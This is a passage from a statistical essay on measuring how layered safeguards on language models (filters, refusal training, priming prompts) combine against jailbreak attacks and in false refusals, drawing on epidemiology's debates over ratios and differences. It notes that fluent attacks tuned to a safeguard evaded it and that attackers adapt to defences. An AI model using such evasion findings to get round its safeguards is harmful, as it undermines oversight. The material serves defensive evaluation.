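Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, describe how pharmacologists have used this experiment to reject Bliss's rule in favour of Siegfried Loewe's, which adds doses instead of multiplying survival rates. They argue that Bliss meant his rule for drugs with different targets and Loewe meant his for drugs with the same target, so the two were never real rivals.

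### Filters and refusal training

Judging by how the layers work, the set model seems to suit filters and the threshold model seems to suit refusal training, but no experiment described here tests this directly.

A filter checks a text and blocks it or lets it through, regardless of how willing the model is to answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, three of the five layers that could block a prompt had identical block rates on Vicuna and Llama-2 for every kind of attack tested, because they run without any input from the model. Each such filter blocks a fixed set of prompts. Two filters' sets can overlap heavily even if the filters run separately, so the overlap must be measured before the multiplicative rule can be justified.

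Refusal training changes the model's general tendency to refuse, so it probably stops borderline attacks first and the most persuasive ones last. A system prompt that primes the model to refuse changes the same tendency. Adding one to a trained model may therefore act like more refusal training, in which case the logistic rule would be the more natural starting point. The multiplicative rule is more natural for refusal training combined with a separate filter, provided the filter is as likely to catch attacks that the training misses as attacks that it stops. This condition fails if the same harmless-looking wording gets past both.

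The assumption that a layer raises the threshold by the same amount for every attack is also strong. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the priming prompt lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 7% to 3%, and of requests with a fixed adversarial suffix from 32% to 13%. The odds ratios are 0.41 and 0.32, and the relative risks are 0.43 and 0.41, so either measure looks fairly stable. Fluent attacks succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. Based on the suffix results, the priming prompt should have lowered that to 47% using the odds ratio or 30% using the relative risk, but the actual rate was 75%. Neither rule carried over from the two attacks fixed in advance to the fluent prompts, which the attacker had tuned with the priming prompt in place.

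### Counting the model's refusals twice

A common mistake is to multiply the attack success rates measured with each layer alone, p10 × p01, without dividing by p00. This counts the model's own refusals twice, because both p10 and p01 include them.

If p00 is 74%, as for the fluent attacks on Vicuna, and neither layer stops anything, then p10 and p01 are also 74%. Their product is 55%, which wrongly suggests that the layers together stop about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Dividing the product by p00 gives the correct answer, 74%.

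The error grows with every layer. Five of the seven safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* left the success rate between 72% and 75%, with no clear effect. Multiplying those five rates gives 22%, while the correct calculation gives 73%. (Both treat the rates as coming from the same attacks, although the attacker tuned prompts to each safeguard separately.)

The error also grows as the model itself gets safer, because the product of n rates is too low by a factor of p00 to the power n − 1. On Llama-2, where 14.7% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, multiplying the rates for two useless layers would give 2.2%, although the true rate would still be 14.7%.

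For two layers tested on the same prompts, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact joint rate as p10 × p01 plus a term that depends on the correlation between successes against each layer. For two useless layers the correlation is 1, and the extra term adds back the missing 19 points. Setting the correlation to zero because the layers are separate is a mistake, since even independent filters show a positive correlation when attacks that the model refuses fail in both tests. With a baseline attack success rate of 74%, two independent filters that each stop half of successful attacks have a correlation of about 0.21.

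Toxicologists avoid the problem by dividing by the untreated result first. *Additive Dose Response Models* sets cell survival without either drug to 1 before multiplying the survival rates. W. S. Abbott, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, published a correction of this kind for insect sprays in 1925. It compares survivors with and without the spray, so insects that would have died anyway are not counted as killed by the spray.

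Multiplying miss rates is correct when each rate describes a filter by itself. Darapaneni and colleagues' calculation of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 meets this condition because 0.3 and 0.5 are the shares of attacks that the two filters miss, and the model's own rate, 0.4, appears only once.

### Sheps's argument for a stable relative risk

Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, had a causal reason for using relative risks when an intervention prevents harm. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains it using Sheps's example of the polio vaccine. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the share of people who would otherwise have caught the disease but were protected by the vaccine. The relative rise in the number of people without polio has no comparable meaning, because the vaccine could not have helped people who would have stayed healthy anyway.

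For a safeguard, the people who would have caught polio correspond to the attacks that would have succeeded, and the relative fall is the share of those attacks that the layer stops.

Huitfeldt and colleagues work out when this share stays the same from one group to another. Their example is penicillin, which can prevent rheumatic fever after a throat infection. Suppose it always works against some strains of the bacterium and never against others. Two groups of patients may have very different risks without treatment, but the relative risk will be the same in both if the susceptible strains are equally common, the drug never causes the fever, and having a susceptible strain is unrelated to a patient's risk without treatment.

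Multiplicative combination needs the same kind of stability. Turning on the first layer changes which attacks can still succeed and lowers the baseline from p00 to p10. If the second layer stops the same share of otherwise successful attacks with or without the first layer, then p11/p10 equals p01/p00, and the relative risks multiply.

This reasoning doesn't support a stable odds ratio. Suppose a layer has an odds ratio of 1/6 for both easy and hard attacks, so that it lowers their success rates from 80% to 40% and from 20% to 4%. In an equal mixture, the rate falls from 50% to 22%, which is an odds ratio of 0.28. If the odds ratio depended only on the share of susceptible attacks, the mixture would have the same odds ratio as its parts. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless the layer has no effect or the groups have identical rates. A relative risk of one half passes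 the test: rates of 80% and 20% fall to 40% and 10%, and the mixture falls from 50% to 25%. (The threshold model can still produce a stable odds ratio within each group, because it doesn't divide attacks into susceptible and resistant ones.)

Huitfeldt and colleagues call their argument purely theoretical, though they cite earlier evidence that relative risks are stable for treatments that reduce risk. Attacks on language models may meet the conditions less often than diseases do. The likelihood filter in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which flags improbable text, works much like the penicillin in the example. It blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix and none of the fluent ones. Its relative risk is therefore 0 for suffix attacks, about 1 for fluent attacks, and in between for a mixture. The filter adds no protection if another layer has already removed the suffix attacks.

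Attackers can also change the mixture on purpose. Huitfeldt suggests that people still differ in genes that affect their response to modern drugs because their ancestors never took those drugs, so natural selection did not remove the differences. Attackers, by contrast, encounter the safeguards and keep the prompts that get through. A relative risk measured on attacks written before a layer existed is therefore likely to look better than one the layer's developer measures later.

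### False refusals combine as a union

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through and the model doesn't refuse. The requests that a stack of filters wrongly blocks are therefore the union of the sets that each filter blocks. For independent filters with error rates f1, f2 and so on, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)...

*Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* uses the same formula for exposure to several chemicals, and notes that when the risks are very small, the combined risk is close to their sum. Under this formula, two filters that wrongly block 1% and 2% of requests together wrongly block 2.98%, close to the sum of 3%.

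The miss rates of independent filters multiply, so each new filter stops fewer additional attacks than the last but wrongly blocks almost as many additional harmless requests. Suppose each filter independently stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Ten filters let through 0.1% of those attacks and block 9.6% of harmless requests. An eleventh stops only another 0.05% of the attacks but blocks another 0.9% of harmless requests.

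The combined false refusal rate of two filters lies between the larger of their rates and the sum of both, so additivity is the worst case for false refusals, whereas it is the best case for catching attacks. Developers therefore want filters that stop different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

The model's own refusals should again be counted only once. For two layers, this means multiplying the shares of prompts answered with each layer alone and dividing by the share the undefended model answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* calculates that its seven safeguards would refuse 81% of harmless prompts if they acted independently, but this counts the model's 8% refusal rate seven times. Counting it once gives 68%, so the 83% measured for the assembled stack is 15 points above the rate expected under independence, rather than 2.

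Sheps's argument supports this way of counting, because a layer can only harm requests that would otherwise get an answer. Huitfeldt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study where a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, multiplying by that ratio gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. A calculation based on the ratio of the shares of people who stay free of the condition gives 1.0027%. When harms are rare, adding the absolute increase in risk gives nearly the same answer as this second method.

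Results for two safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* allow a rough test of these rules. The guard model raised false refusals from 8% to 26% on one set of harmless prompts. On a second set, where the undefended model refused 16%, Sheps's rule predicts 32% with the guard model, and the ratio of refusal rates predicts 52%. The measured rate was 35%. The priming prompt raised the rate from 8% to 39% on the first set. On the second set, Sheps's rule predicts 44% and the ratio predicts 78%, but the measured rate was 86%. Sheps's rule worked well for the guard model, which is a classifier, but badly for the priming prompt, which changes the model's tendency to refuse.

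## How logistic regression handles two safeguards together

The calculations so far need only four rates, but a real test usually mixes several kinds of attack, target models and harmful topics. Analysts use regression to separate the layers' effects from these other differences. For a yes-or-no outcome, they most often use logistic regression, which measures interaction on the logistic scale.

Much of logistic regression's popularity comes from its convenience. VanderWeele and Knol explain that models built on the probability or log scale often fail to reach a solution once they include other predictors, because nothing keeps their predictions between 0 and 1. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, and standard software prints its interaction estimate automatically. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals. Of these studies, 61% assessed interaction or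 effect modification, but only one reported a measure of it on the additive scale.

### The model and its four coefficients

Let A be 1 when the first layer is on and 0 when it is off, let B do the same for the second layer, and let P be the probability that an attack succeeds. The model is

logit P = b0 + b1 A + b2 B + b3 AB,

where logit P is the log-odds of success. The product AB equals 1 only when both layers are on, so b3 affects only the fourth cell. The last column below gives the coefficients for the earlier worked example, with rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 6%.

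| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Log-odds of success with neither layer | 1.39 |
| b1 | Change in log-odds from adding the first layer while the second is off | −1.79 |
| b2 | Change in log-odds from adding the second layer while the first is off | −2.77 |
| b3 | Further change when both are on, beyond b1 + b2 | 0.43 |

Raising e to the power b1 or b2 gives the odds ratio for that layer alone, here 1/6 for the first and 1/16 for the second. Doing the same with b3 gives 1.53, which analysts often call the odds ratio for the interaction. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, point out that it is a ratio of two odds ratios. The first layer's odds ratio is 1/6 without the second layer and about 1/3.9 with it, which is 1.53 times as large.

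The coefficient b1 is also easy to misread, because in a model with a product term it measures the first layer's effect only when the second layer is off. If a developer always runs both layers, the first layer's effect is b1 + b3.

### A product term of zero and a 24-point shortfall

If the joint rate were 4% instead of 6%, it would exactly match the logistic rule's prediction for this pair, so b3 would be zero and the software would report no interaction.

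On the probability scale, the joint reduction is 76 percentage points, 24 fewer than the sum of the separate reductions. A test of b3 cannot detect this difference, because it checks whether odds ratios multiply, not whether risk reductions add.

The 24-point shortfall comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which converts log-odds into probabilities. The curve is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. Its slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.038 at 4%. The first layer always lowers the log-odds by 1.79. Without the second layer, this reduces the success rate from 80% to 40%, a fall of 40 points across the steep part of the curve. With the second layer in place, the success rate starts at 20%, where the curve is flatter, and falls to 4%. That is a fall of 16 points, 24 fewer than without the second layer.

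### Ai and Norton's result

The economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton drew attention to this problem in 2003. They defined interaction as a change in the effect of one variable on the probability when another variable changes. For two variables that can take any value, this is a cross derivative, which for the logistic model equals

b3 P(1 − P) + (b1 + b3 B)(b2 + b3 A) P(1 − P)(1 − 2P).

The first part comes from the product term and always has the same sign as b3. The second part comes from the curvature of the logistic curve and changes sign when P passes 50%.

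A layer is either on or off, so the derivative becomes a difference of differences. If F converts log-odds to a probability and c is the combined contribution of all the other predictors, the interaction is

In a logistic regression with two safeguards, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, the interaction effect on the probability scale is F(b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 + c) − F(b0 + b1 + c) − F(b0 + b2 + c) + F(b0 + c). Here F is the logistic function, b0 is the intercept, b1 and b2 are the safeguards' coefficients, b3 is the coefficient on their product, and c is the combined contribution of any other variables in the model.

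This is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, calculated for one kind of attack at a time. Norton and colleagues conclude that the interaction can be large even if b3 is zero, that its size depends on the other predictors, that its sign can differ from that of b3, and that a significance test on b3 doesn't test the interaction.

Suppose the regression includes the type of attack as a predictor, the two layers have odds ratios of 1/6 and 1/16 against every type, and b3 is zero.

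| Type of attack | Neither layer | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain to work | 99% | 94.3% | 86.1% | 50.8% | −30.6 |
| Usually works | 80% | 40% | 20% | 4% | +24.0 |
| Seldom works | 20% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | +14.7 |

The last column uses unrounded rates. Against the strongest attacks, the pair prevents 31 percentage points more than the sum of the separate reductions. The first layer alone barely lowers these attacks' success rate, because it starts on the flat upper end of the curve. The second layer lowers the rate to where the curve is steeper, and the first then removes another 35 points. With these odds ratios, the pair prevents more than the sum when the baseline is above about 91%, and less when it is below.

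If b3 is 0.43 instead of zero, the three interactions become −20, +26 and +15 percentage points. The positive b3 means the odds of a successful attack fall by less than the multiplied odds ratios predict. Yet against the strongest attacks, the two safeguards together still lower the success rate by more than the sum of their separate reductions. A developer who assumed that the interaction in attack success rates has the same sign as b3 would get the sign wrong for those attacks.

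This misreading used to be almost universal. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models and found none that interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize's *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects* (2019) found that 50 of the 53 articles it checked in the *American Sociological Review* judged the interaction only by the coefficient on the product term.

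### Whether the curvature counts as interaction

Not everyone accepts that these articles made a mistake. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates "conceptual" interactions, in which variables really influence each other, from "mechanical" ones, which come from the logistic curve. In his example, someone who loves a house is already almost sure to buy it, so learning that it is also a good investment hardly changes the probability, but that doesn't mean the buyer cares less about money. He argues that in a logistic regression, the coefficient b3 captures only the conceptual part, while Ai and Norton's measure combines both.

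Simonsohn would choose the measure based on the research question. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework. If the school wants to know how many more students will get an A, the ceiling on grades is a real limit on the effect, because strong students would have got an A anyway. If grades are only a proxy for students' involvement, the ceiling hides part of the effect, and b3 is the better measure.

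Mize assumes that the probability is the natural unit for a yes-or-no outcome, so an interaction counts only if it appears in probabilities. The editors of the *American Sociological Review* took a similar position in 2018, declaring "the case is closed" against using the product term's coefficient to draw conclusions about interaction. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, a course page by a co-author of a widely used add-on for the statistics program Stata, disputes this. The main objection is that Mize's approach can find a significant interaction in a model whose product term is zero.

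Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, treats the ratio of odds and the difference in odds as answers to different questions. In his data on American women, a college degree multiplied the odds of having a high-status job by 2.47 for white women and by 1.48 times that factor for black women, though this disparity could be due to chance. The degree added 0.47 to the odds for white women and 0.36 for black women, who started from much lower odds. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the ratio adjusts for the different starting points.

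Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, shows how to separate the two parts. For policy studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one before and after a change, he finds the policy's effect by subtracting the interaction that the curve would have produced without the policy. The remainder always has the same sign as b3. The same subtraction splits the 26-point shortfall in the worked example, where the joint rate was 6%. With b3 at zero, the rate would have been 4%, so the curvature accounts for 24 points and the product term for the other 2.

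For safeguards, the answer depends on what the developer wants to know. An attack success rate usually matters in itself. If the developer wants to know how many attacks a second layer will stop once the first is running, the flattening at the end of the curve is a real effect, as the ceiling on grades is, and the developer should count all 26 points.

b3 seems more suitable for testing whether one layer interferes with the other, but only if the logistic curve describes how the layers work. It doesn't describe two filters that miss attacks independently. If the baseline rate is 80% and the filters separately reduce it to 40% and 20%, their joint rate is 10%, which gives a b3 of 0.98. In Simonsohn's terms, that would be a conceptual interaction, even though the filters never exchange a signal. His distinction works best for layers that raise a shared threshold, as refusal training and a priming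 prompt might.

*Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, from the same course site, similarly concludes that if the interaction changes with the choice of model, an analyst who wants to draw substantive conclusions from it has to justify the model on substantive grounds. When a reader asked about Ai and Norton's method, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) replied that for nonlinear functions there is "no single summary that tells the whole story".

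### Why the model still needs a product term

Curvature alone can produce an interaction in probabilities, even when the model omits the product term AB. Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010), in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, show that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful interaction in probabilities. Rainey (2015), in *Compression and Conditional Effects*, replies that omitting the term biases researchers, sometimes heavily, towards finding an interaction. In his simulations, including it removed most of the bias.

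As the course page on average probabilities explains, odds ratios must multiply in a model without a product term. If both layers have an effect, this almost always implies some interaction on the probability scale. With enough data, that interaction will test as significant even if the real effects are additive. The analyst therefore has to include the product term AB so that a result of no interaction in probabilities is possible.

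### From a fitted model to four average rates

In *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd distinguish the scale of estimation from the scale of interest. An analyst can fit the model on the logistic scale, where fitting is easy, then convert the results into probabilities.

1. Fit the logistic model with A, B, AB and the other predictors, such as attack type and target model.
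2. Take every attack in the data and set A and B to 0, whatever layers it really faced. Calculate its predicted probability of success, and average these probabilities over all attacks to get the first rate, P00.
3. Do the same with only A set to 1, with only B set to 1, and with both set to 1. The averages are P10, P01 and P11.
4. Subtract to get each layer's absolute risk reduction, then calculate P11 − P10 − P01 + P00. Mize calls this contrast a second difference, because it is a difference between two differences.
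5. Estimate its standard error. The delta method does this with calculus, using the uncertainty in the coefficients. Alternatively, the analyst can resample the data many times and repeat the whole calculation, a procedure known as bootstrapping.

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of the three types of attack in the table above, and b3 is zero. The four averages are 66.3%, 46.1%, 35.9% and 18.3%, and their contrast is 2.7 points. The layers aren't close to additive for any of the three types, but this contrast makes them look almost additive.

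The economist William Greene objected to averages for this reason. According to Simonsohn, he considered the average interaction nearly meaningless and preferred to plot the interaction across the range of the predictors. In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2010), Greene also argues that significance tests of these effects are not necessarily informative. The average is still useful for estimating how many attacks get through if the test set has the same mixture of attacks as real use. A developer who doesn't know that mixture should report the four rates for each type of attack.

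The averages should all cover the same attacks, as the measured cells should. The course page works through 563,089 traffic stops in San Francisco, where police were more likely to search the vehicles of men and of black drivers. The gap in search rates between black and other drivers was wider for men than for women, by 6.0 points in one program's results and 5.9 in another's. The results differed because the code for one program averaged each sex's gap over drivers of that sex, while the code for the other averaged both gaps over all drivers. The discrepancy is trivial there, but it could be large in a red-team test where one cell contains mostly easy attacks.

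### Linear and log-binomial models

An analyst can also fit the same four terms on another scale. The linear probability model replaces logit P with P, and the log-binomial model replaces it with the logarithm of P. With no other predictors, all three models reproduce the four measured rates exactly, but their product-term coefficients differ, as shown here for rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 4%.

| Model | Product term | What it means |
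|---|---|---|
| Linear probability | +0.24 | The joint reduction is 24 points short of additive |
| Log-binomial | −0.92, a ratio of 0.40 | The joint rate is 0.4 times what multiplied relative risks predict |
| Logistic | 0, a ratio of 1 | The odds ratios multiply exactly |

Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, fitted linear, log-binomial and logistic models to a reconstructed data set on lung cancer deaths among 17,800 asbestos workers and 73,763 other workers. In the linear model, smokers with asbestos exposure had about 438 more deaths per 100,000 than the two separate effects would add up to, with a 95% interval from 214 to 661. The log-binomial and logistic models showed no interaction, with p-values of about 0.96. Thompson and Zhao recommend the linear model when the question is about additivity, because its product term measures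 the departure from additivity directly, in units that are easy to understand.

Without a product term, the linear model predicts an impossible −20% for the pair in the worked example, as the additive rule does. Adding the term fixes the example's four cells but doesn't help with other predictors. If the first layer lowers the success rate by 40 points for attacks that succeed 80% of the time, a linear model will also subtract 40 points for attacks that succeed 20% of the time, giving a negative rate, unless the analyst adds a separate term for them.

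The course page on model dependence gives the example of political donations by 46,510 American professors. Donations to Republican candidates were more common among men and in more Republican districts. The linear model predicted negative probabilities for women in the most Democratic districts. The district mattered more for men in the linear model but more for women in the logistic model, and the product term was highly significant in both.

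The log-binomial model can predict a success rate above 100%, though not a negative one. If one type of attack succeeds 5% of the time and another 20% with both layers on, the model without further terms applies the same fourfold ratio when the layers are off. If the first type then succeeds 30% of the time, the model predicts 120% for the second. Such predictions are likely in red-team tests because their baseline rates are high. VanderWeele and Knol mention a modified form of Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, as a more reliable way to estimate relative risks when the outcome is common.

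### Relative excess risk due to interaction

Epidemiologists often want to assess additivity when they have only ratios. For this they use the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1,

where each RR is a relative risk compared with the cell that has neither factor. It equals p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 divided by p00, so it is zero exactly when the effects are additive. For rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 4%, it is 0.05 − 0.50 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.30, or 24 points divided by 80.

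RERI is a poor measure of an interaction's size because it is divided by the baseline. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the interaction is 2 points for both men and women, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's baseline is half as high. Of the three types of attack above, those that seldom work have the largest RERI, 0.74, even though their interaction in points is smaller than that of the attacks that usually work. Thompson and Zhao say RERI is also hard to interpret. In their asbestos data it was 38.7, with an interval from 15.9 to 132.6, which is much less informative than a number of deaths.

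Analysts often replace relative risks with odds ratios from a logistic regression, which can cause a more serious failure. The substitution is acceptable for rare outcomes, but Campbell, Gatto and Schwartz show in *Distributional interaction* that it can fail at a baseline risk of only 6%. In their example, the relative risks are 6 for the first factor, 2 for the second and 7 for both, so the effects are exactly additive and RERI is 0. Computing RERI from the corresponding odds ratios gives 1.4.

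For safeguards, the odds-ratio version can even have the wrong sign. If b3 is zero, it simplifies to

(1 − OR10)(1 − OR01),

where OR10 and OR01 are the two layers' separate odds ratios. This is positive whenever both layers reduce attacks, whatever the baseline. For the three types of attack it is always 0.78, although the correct RERI is −0.31 for the attacks that are nearly certain to work. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that the layers always fall short of additive.

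A related measure, the synergy index, divides RR11 − 1 by the sum of RR10 − 1 and RR01 − 1. For protective factors, both the numerator and denominator are negative, so the usual interpretation reverses. In the example the index is 0.76, which would normally mean that the combined risk is lower than additive, but RERI correctly indicates that it is higher. VanderWeele and Knol advise against reporting the index unless the denominator is positive.

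### Odds ratios do not average

As an earlier example showed, a layer with the same odds ratio against easy and hard attacks has an odds ratio closer to 1 against a mixture of them. The difference can be large enough to mislead anyone comparing regression results. Suppose half the attacks in a test have a baseline success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, and a layer has an odds ratio of 1/9 against both.

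| | Without the layer | With the layer | Reduction | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.56 | 1/9 |
| Weak attacks | 10% | 1.2% | 8.8 points | 0.12 | 1/9 |
| All attacks | 50% | 25.6% | 24.4 points | 0.51 | 1/2.9 |

The overall reduction is the average of the two groups' reductions, and the overall relative risk lies between their separate relative risks. But the overall odds ratio is much closer to 1 than either group's odds ratio. The test isn't at fault, since each group is the same size with and without the layer. Combining the groups averages their probabilities, and because odds are a nonlinear function of probability, the overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the separate ones.

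Two testers could therefore study the same layer on the same attacks and report odds ratios of 1/9 and 1/2.9, depending on whether their models included the type of attack. *Stata tip 134* (Dow, Norton and Donahoe, 2019) warns that adding predictors to a logistic model changes its odds ratios, so analysts cannot compare them between models. Differences in average probabilities are more robust. If both testers converted their results to average probabilities, they would get the same reduction of 24.4 percentage points.

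Pooling can also create a product term where none exists. If a second layer also has an odds ratio of 1/9 and b3 is zero for both types of attack, the four overall rates are 50%, 25.6%, 25.6% and 5.1%. A model that ignores attack type then gives a b3 of −0.80, so the joint odds are less than half of what we would predict from the separate odds ratios. The layers seem to reinforce each other on the logistic scale, although they don't for either type of attack.

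Dow and colleagues recommend that analysts routinely calculate both ratios and differences unless they have a strong theoretical reason to prefer one.

### One result in three units

Anthropic's report that its first classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% illustrates how much the unit affects the impression a result makes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 86 − 4.4 | 81.6 points |
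| Fall in risk | 86 / 4.4 | about 20-fold |
| Fall in odds | (0.86 / 0.14) / (0.044 / 0.956) | about 133-fold |

Anthropic describes the result as blocking 95% of the attacks that would otherwise get through, which matches the 20-fold fall in risk. Mistaking the 133-fold fall in odds for a fall in risk would give an expected success rate of about 0.65%, roughly a seventh of the actual rate.

With refusal training as layer A and the classifiers as layer B in the regression, the change in log-odds between the two figures is b2 + b3 = −4.89. Estimating b2 and b3 separately would require data from the conditions without refusal training, which are missing.

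## The argument over absolute differences and ratios

In the 1950s, when the first large studies of smokers appeared, epidemiologists argued about whether to compare the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers by subtraction or by division. Subtraction drew attention to heart disease and division to lung cancer, so the choice affected which diseases researchers were prepared to blame on smoking.

### Berkson's reading of the smoking studies

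Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, preferred absolute differences to ratios, although he had done much to popularise the logistic scale. The biographical article *Joseph Berkson* credits him with introducing the logit model in 1944 and naming it by analogy with Bliss's earlier probit model.

In *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, Poole (2010) reconstructs the dispute with figures from a study that followed 187,783 American men for 44 months. The table gives some of the study's death rates per 100,000 person-years. The last two columns were evidently calculated from the unrounded rates.

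| Cause of death | Smokers | Non-smokers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 104 | 10 | 10.7 | 94 |
| Coronary artery disease | 879 | 516 | 1.7 | 363 |
| Respiratory disease other than cancer | 60 | 22 | 2.9 | 39 |
| Cerebral vascular lesions | 145 | 112 | 1.3 | 33 |

Ratios make smoking look like a specific cause of lung cancer with weak links to other diseases. But the absolute difference in deaths associated with smoking is almost four times as large for coronary disease as for lung cancer, and smoking is also associated with extra deaths from many other causes.

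Berkson thought the second picture linked smoking to too many diseases to be believable. In his 1958 paper he called it "quite incredible that smoking should cause all these diseases," and in 1960 he asked, "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" He already suspected in the 1958 paper that something else explained all the associations at once.

He was wrong about smoking and lung cancer, but his logic was sound, as Poole points out. He reasoned that either the studies had a serious flaw or smoking caused many diseases, and the second turned out to be true.

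The 1958 paper also argued that a given number of extra deaths from a common disease reflects a stronger effect than the same number from a rare one, because fewer people would otherwise have escaped the common disease. This amounts to comparing smokers' and non-smokers' chances of avoiding death from each disease. If we treat the rates in the table as yearly risks, non-smokers were 1.0009 times as likely as smokers to avoid death from lung cancer and 1.0037 times as likely to avoid death from coronary disease. These are also ratios, but they rank the two diseases in the same order as the differences do.

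Berrington de González and Cox cite Berkson's 1958 paper when they write that, from a public health perspective, it may be preferable to use the probability scale instead of, or alongside, the logistic scale. An analyst can then read the results as differences in numbers of people. They do not attribute to Berkson a general rule against ratios. Their own "overriding concern" is that the scale be easy to interpret.

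Berkson returned to the subject in two papers in the journal *Biometrics*, one in 1968 and one in 1972. Both titles refer to the problem of "no interaction", which is how to define the absence of interaction in a table of counts. The 1972 title also includes the logistic function.

### The reply from Cornfield and colleagues

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the sceptics and assigned each kind of measure a different use. Ratios would help researchers judge whether an association was causal and compare an agent with other possible causes of the same disease. Once researchers knew an effect was causal, absolute measures would show how much it mattered for public health.

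Their main argument for ratios concerned hidden causes. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If such a trait explained the whole association, it would have to be more common in smokers than in nonsmokers by a factor at least as large as the relative risk. Even if only people with the trait got lung cancer, the rate among smokers would be higher only by the factor by which the trait was more common among them.

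Cornfield and his colleagues used relative risks of about 9 for smokers in general and about 60 for heavy smokers, according to Zwahlen (2009), *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*. No one could name a trait that differed so much between smokers and non-smokers.

They also tested another of Berkson's suggestions, that the studies had enrolled unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the two groups' death rates should have converged as the studies went on, but the association with lung cancer was stronger in the later part of the study.

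Hill (1965) made a similar division in *The Environment and Disease*, writing that the choice "depends upon what we want to know". In a study of British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers a year and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. Hill would use the difference, 2.20 per 1,000, to count extra deaths, but he found the ratio of 32 far more informative about the cause.

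Hill's other example was the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Customers of a company supplying polluted water had 71 deaths per 10,000 houses, against 5 for customers of a rival with cleaner water. The difference is less than one death per hundred houses, but the 14-fold ratio was evidence that the water was the cause. A ratio can also be useful when a layer is tested on an attack that seldom works. If the attack's success rate falls from 0.71% to 0.05%, the difference is only 0.66 percentage points, but the ratio suggests that the layer acts on that kind of attack.

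### Poole's critique

Poole argues that none of the three formal arguments in the 1959 paper shows ratios to be better for judging causes.

The argument about hidden traits also applies to differences. If a trait explains the whole association, the difference between its prevalence in smokers and in non-smokers must be at least as large as the risk difference. Cornfield and colleagues derived an equation from which this result follows in one step, but they did not take that step.

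That step might have helped with heart disease. One study had asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. About 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers answered "very often", a ratio of 2.6. That ratio was far too small to explain the ratio of 10.7 for lung cancer, but bad temper could still have explained the ratio of 1.7 for coronary disease.

The absolute differences nearly rule out bad temper as the explanation. Its prevalence differed by 1.2 percentage points between smokers and nonsmokers, while smokers' risk of coronary death in the American study was 1.3 points higher over 44 months. To account for that difference in risk, bad temper would have to raise a man's risk of death by more than 100 points, which is impossible. But in a ten-year study of British doctors, the difference in risk was about 1.2 points, so bad temper could just about explain it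 if it killed nearly every man who had it.

Poole conjectures that the preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease. The US Surgeon General first stated plainly in 1979 that smoking was causally related to the disease.

Poole shows that the 1959 paper's second argument, that the presence of other causes lowers a relative risk, was circular. Cornfield and colleagues assumed what they called a small risk, but their condition also holds for risks between 95% and 99%. The condition amounts to assuming that the relative risk is smaller when the other cause is present, which is what they wanted to prove.

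The third argument concerned errors in diagnosis. Suppose the true risks are 2% and 1%, and doctors wrongly diagnose 2% of healthy people in both groups. The relative risk falls from 2.0 to 1.3, but the risk difference falls only from 1 percentage point to 0.98. Cornfield and colleagues counted this in favour of the ratio. Poole replies that we should prefer the measure that stays nearly correct.

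Tests of safeguards have the same problem when a judge counts some failed attacks as successes. If the judge does this to a share f of failures, a true success rate of p becomes

p(1 − f) + f.

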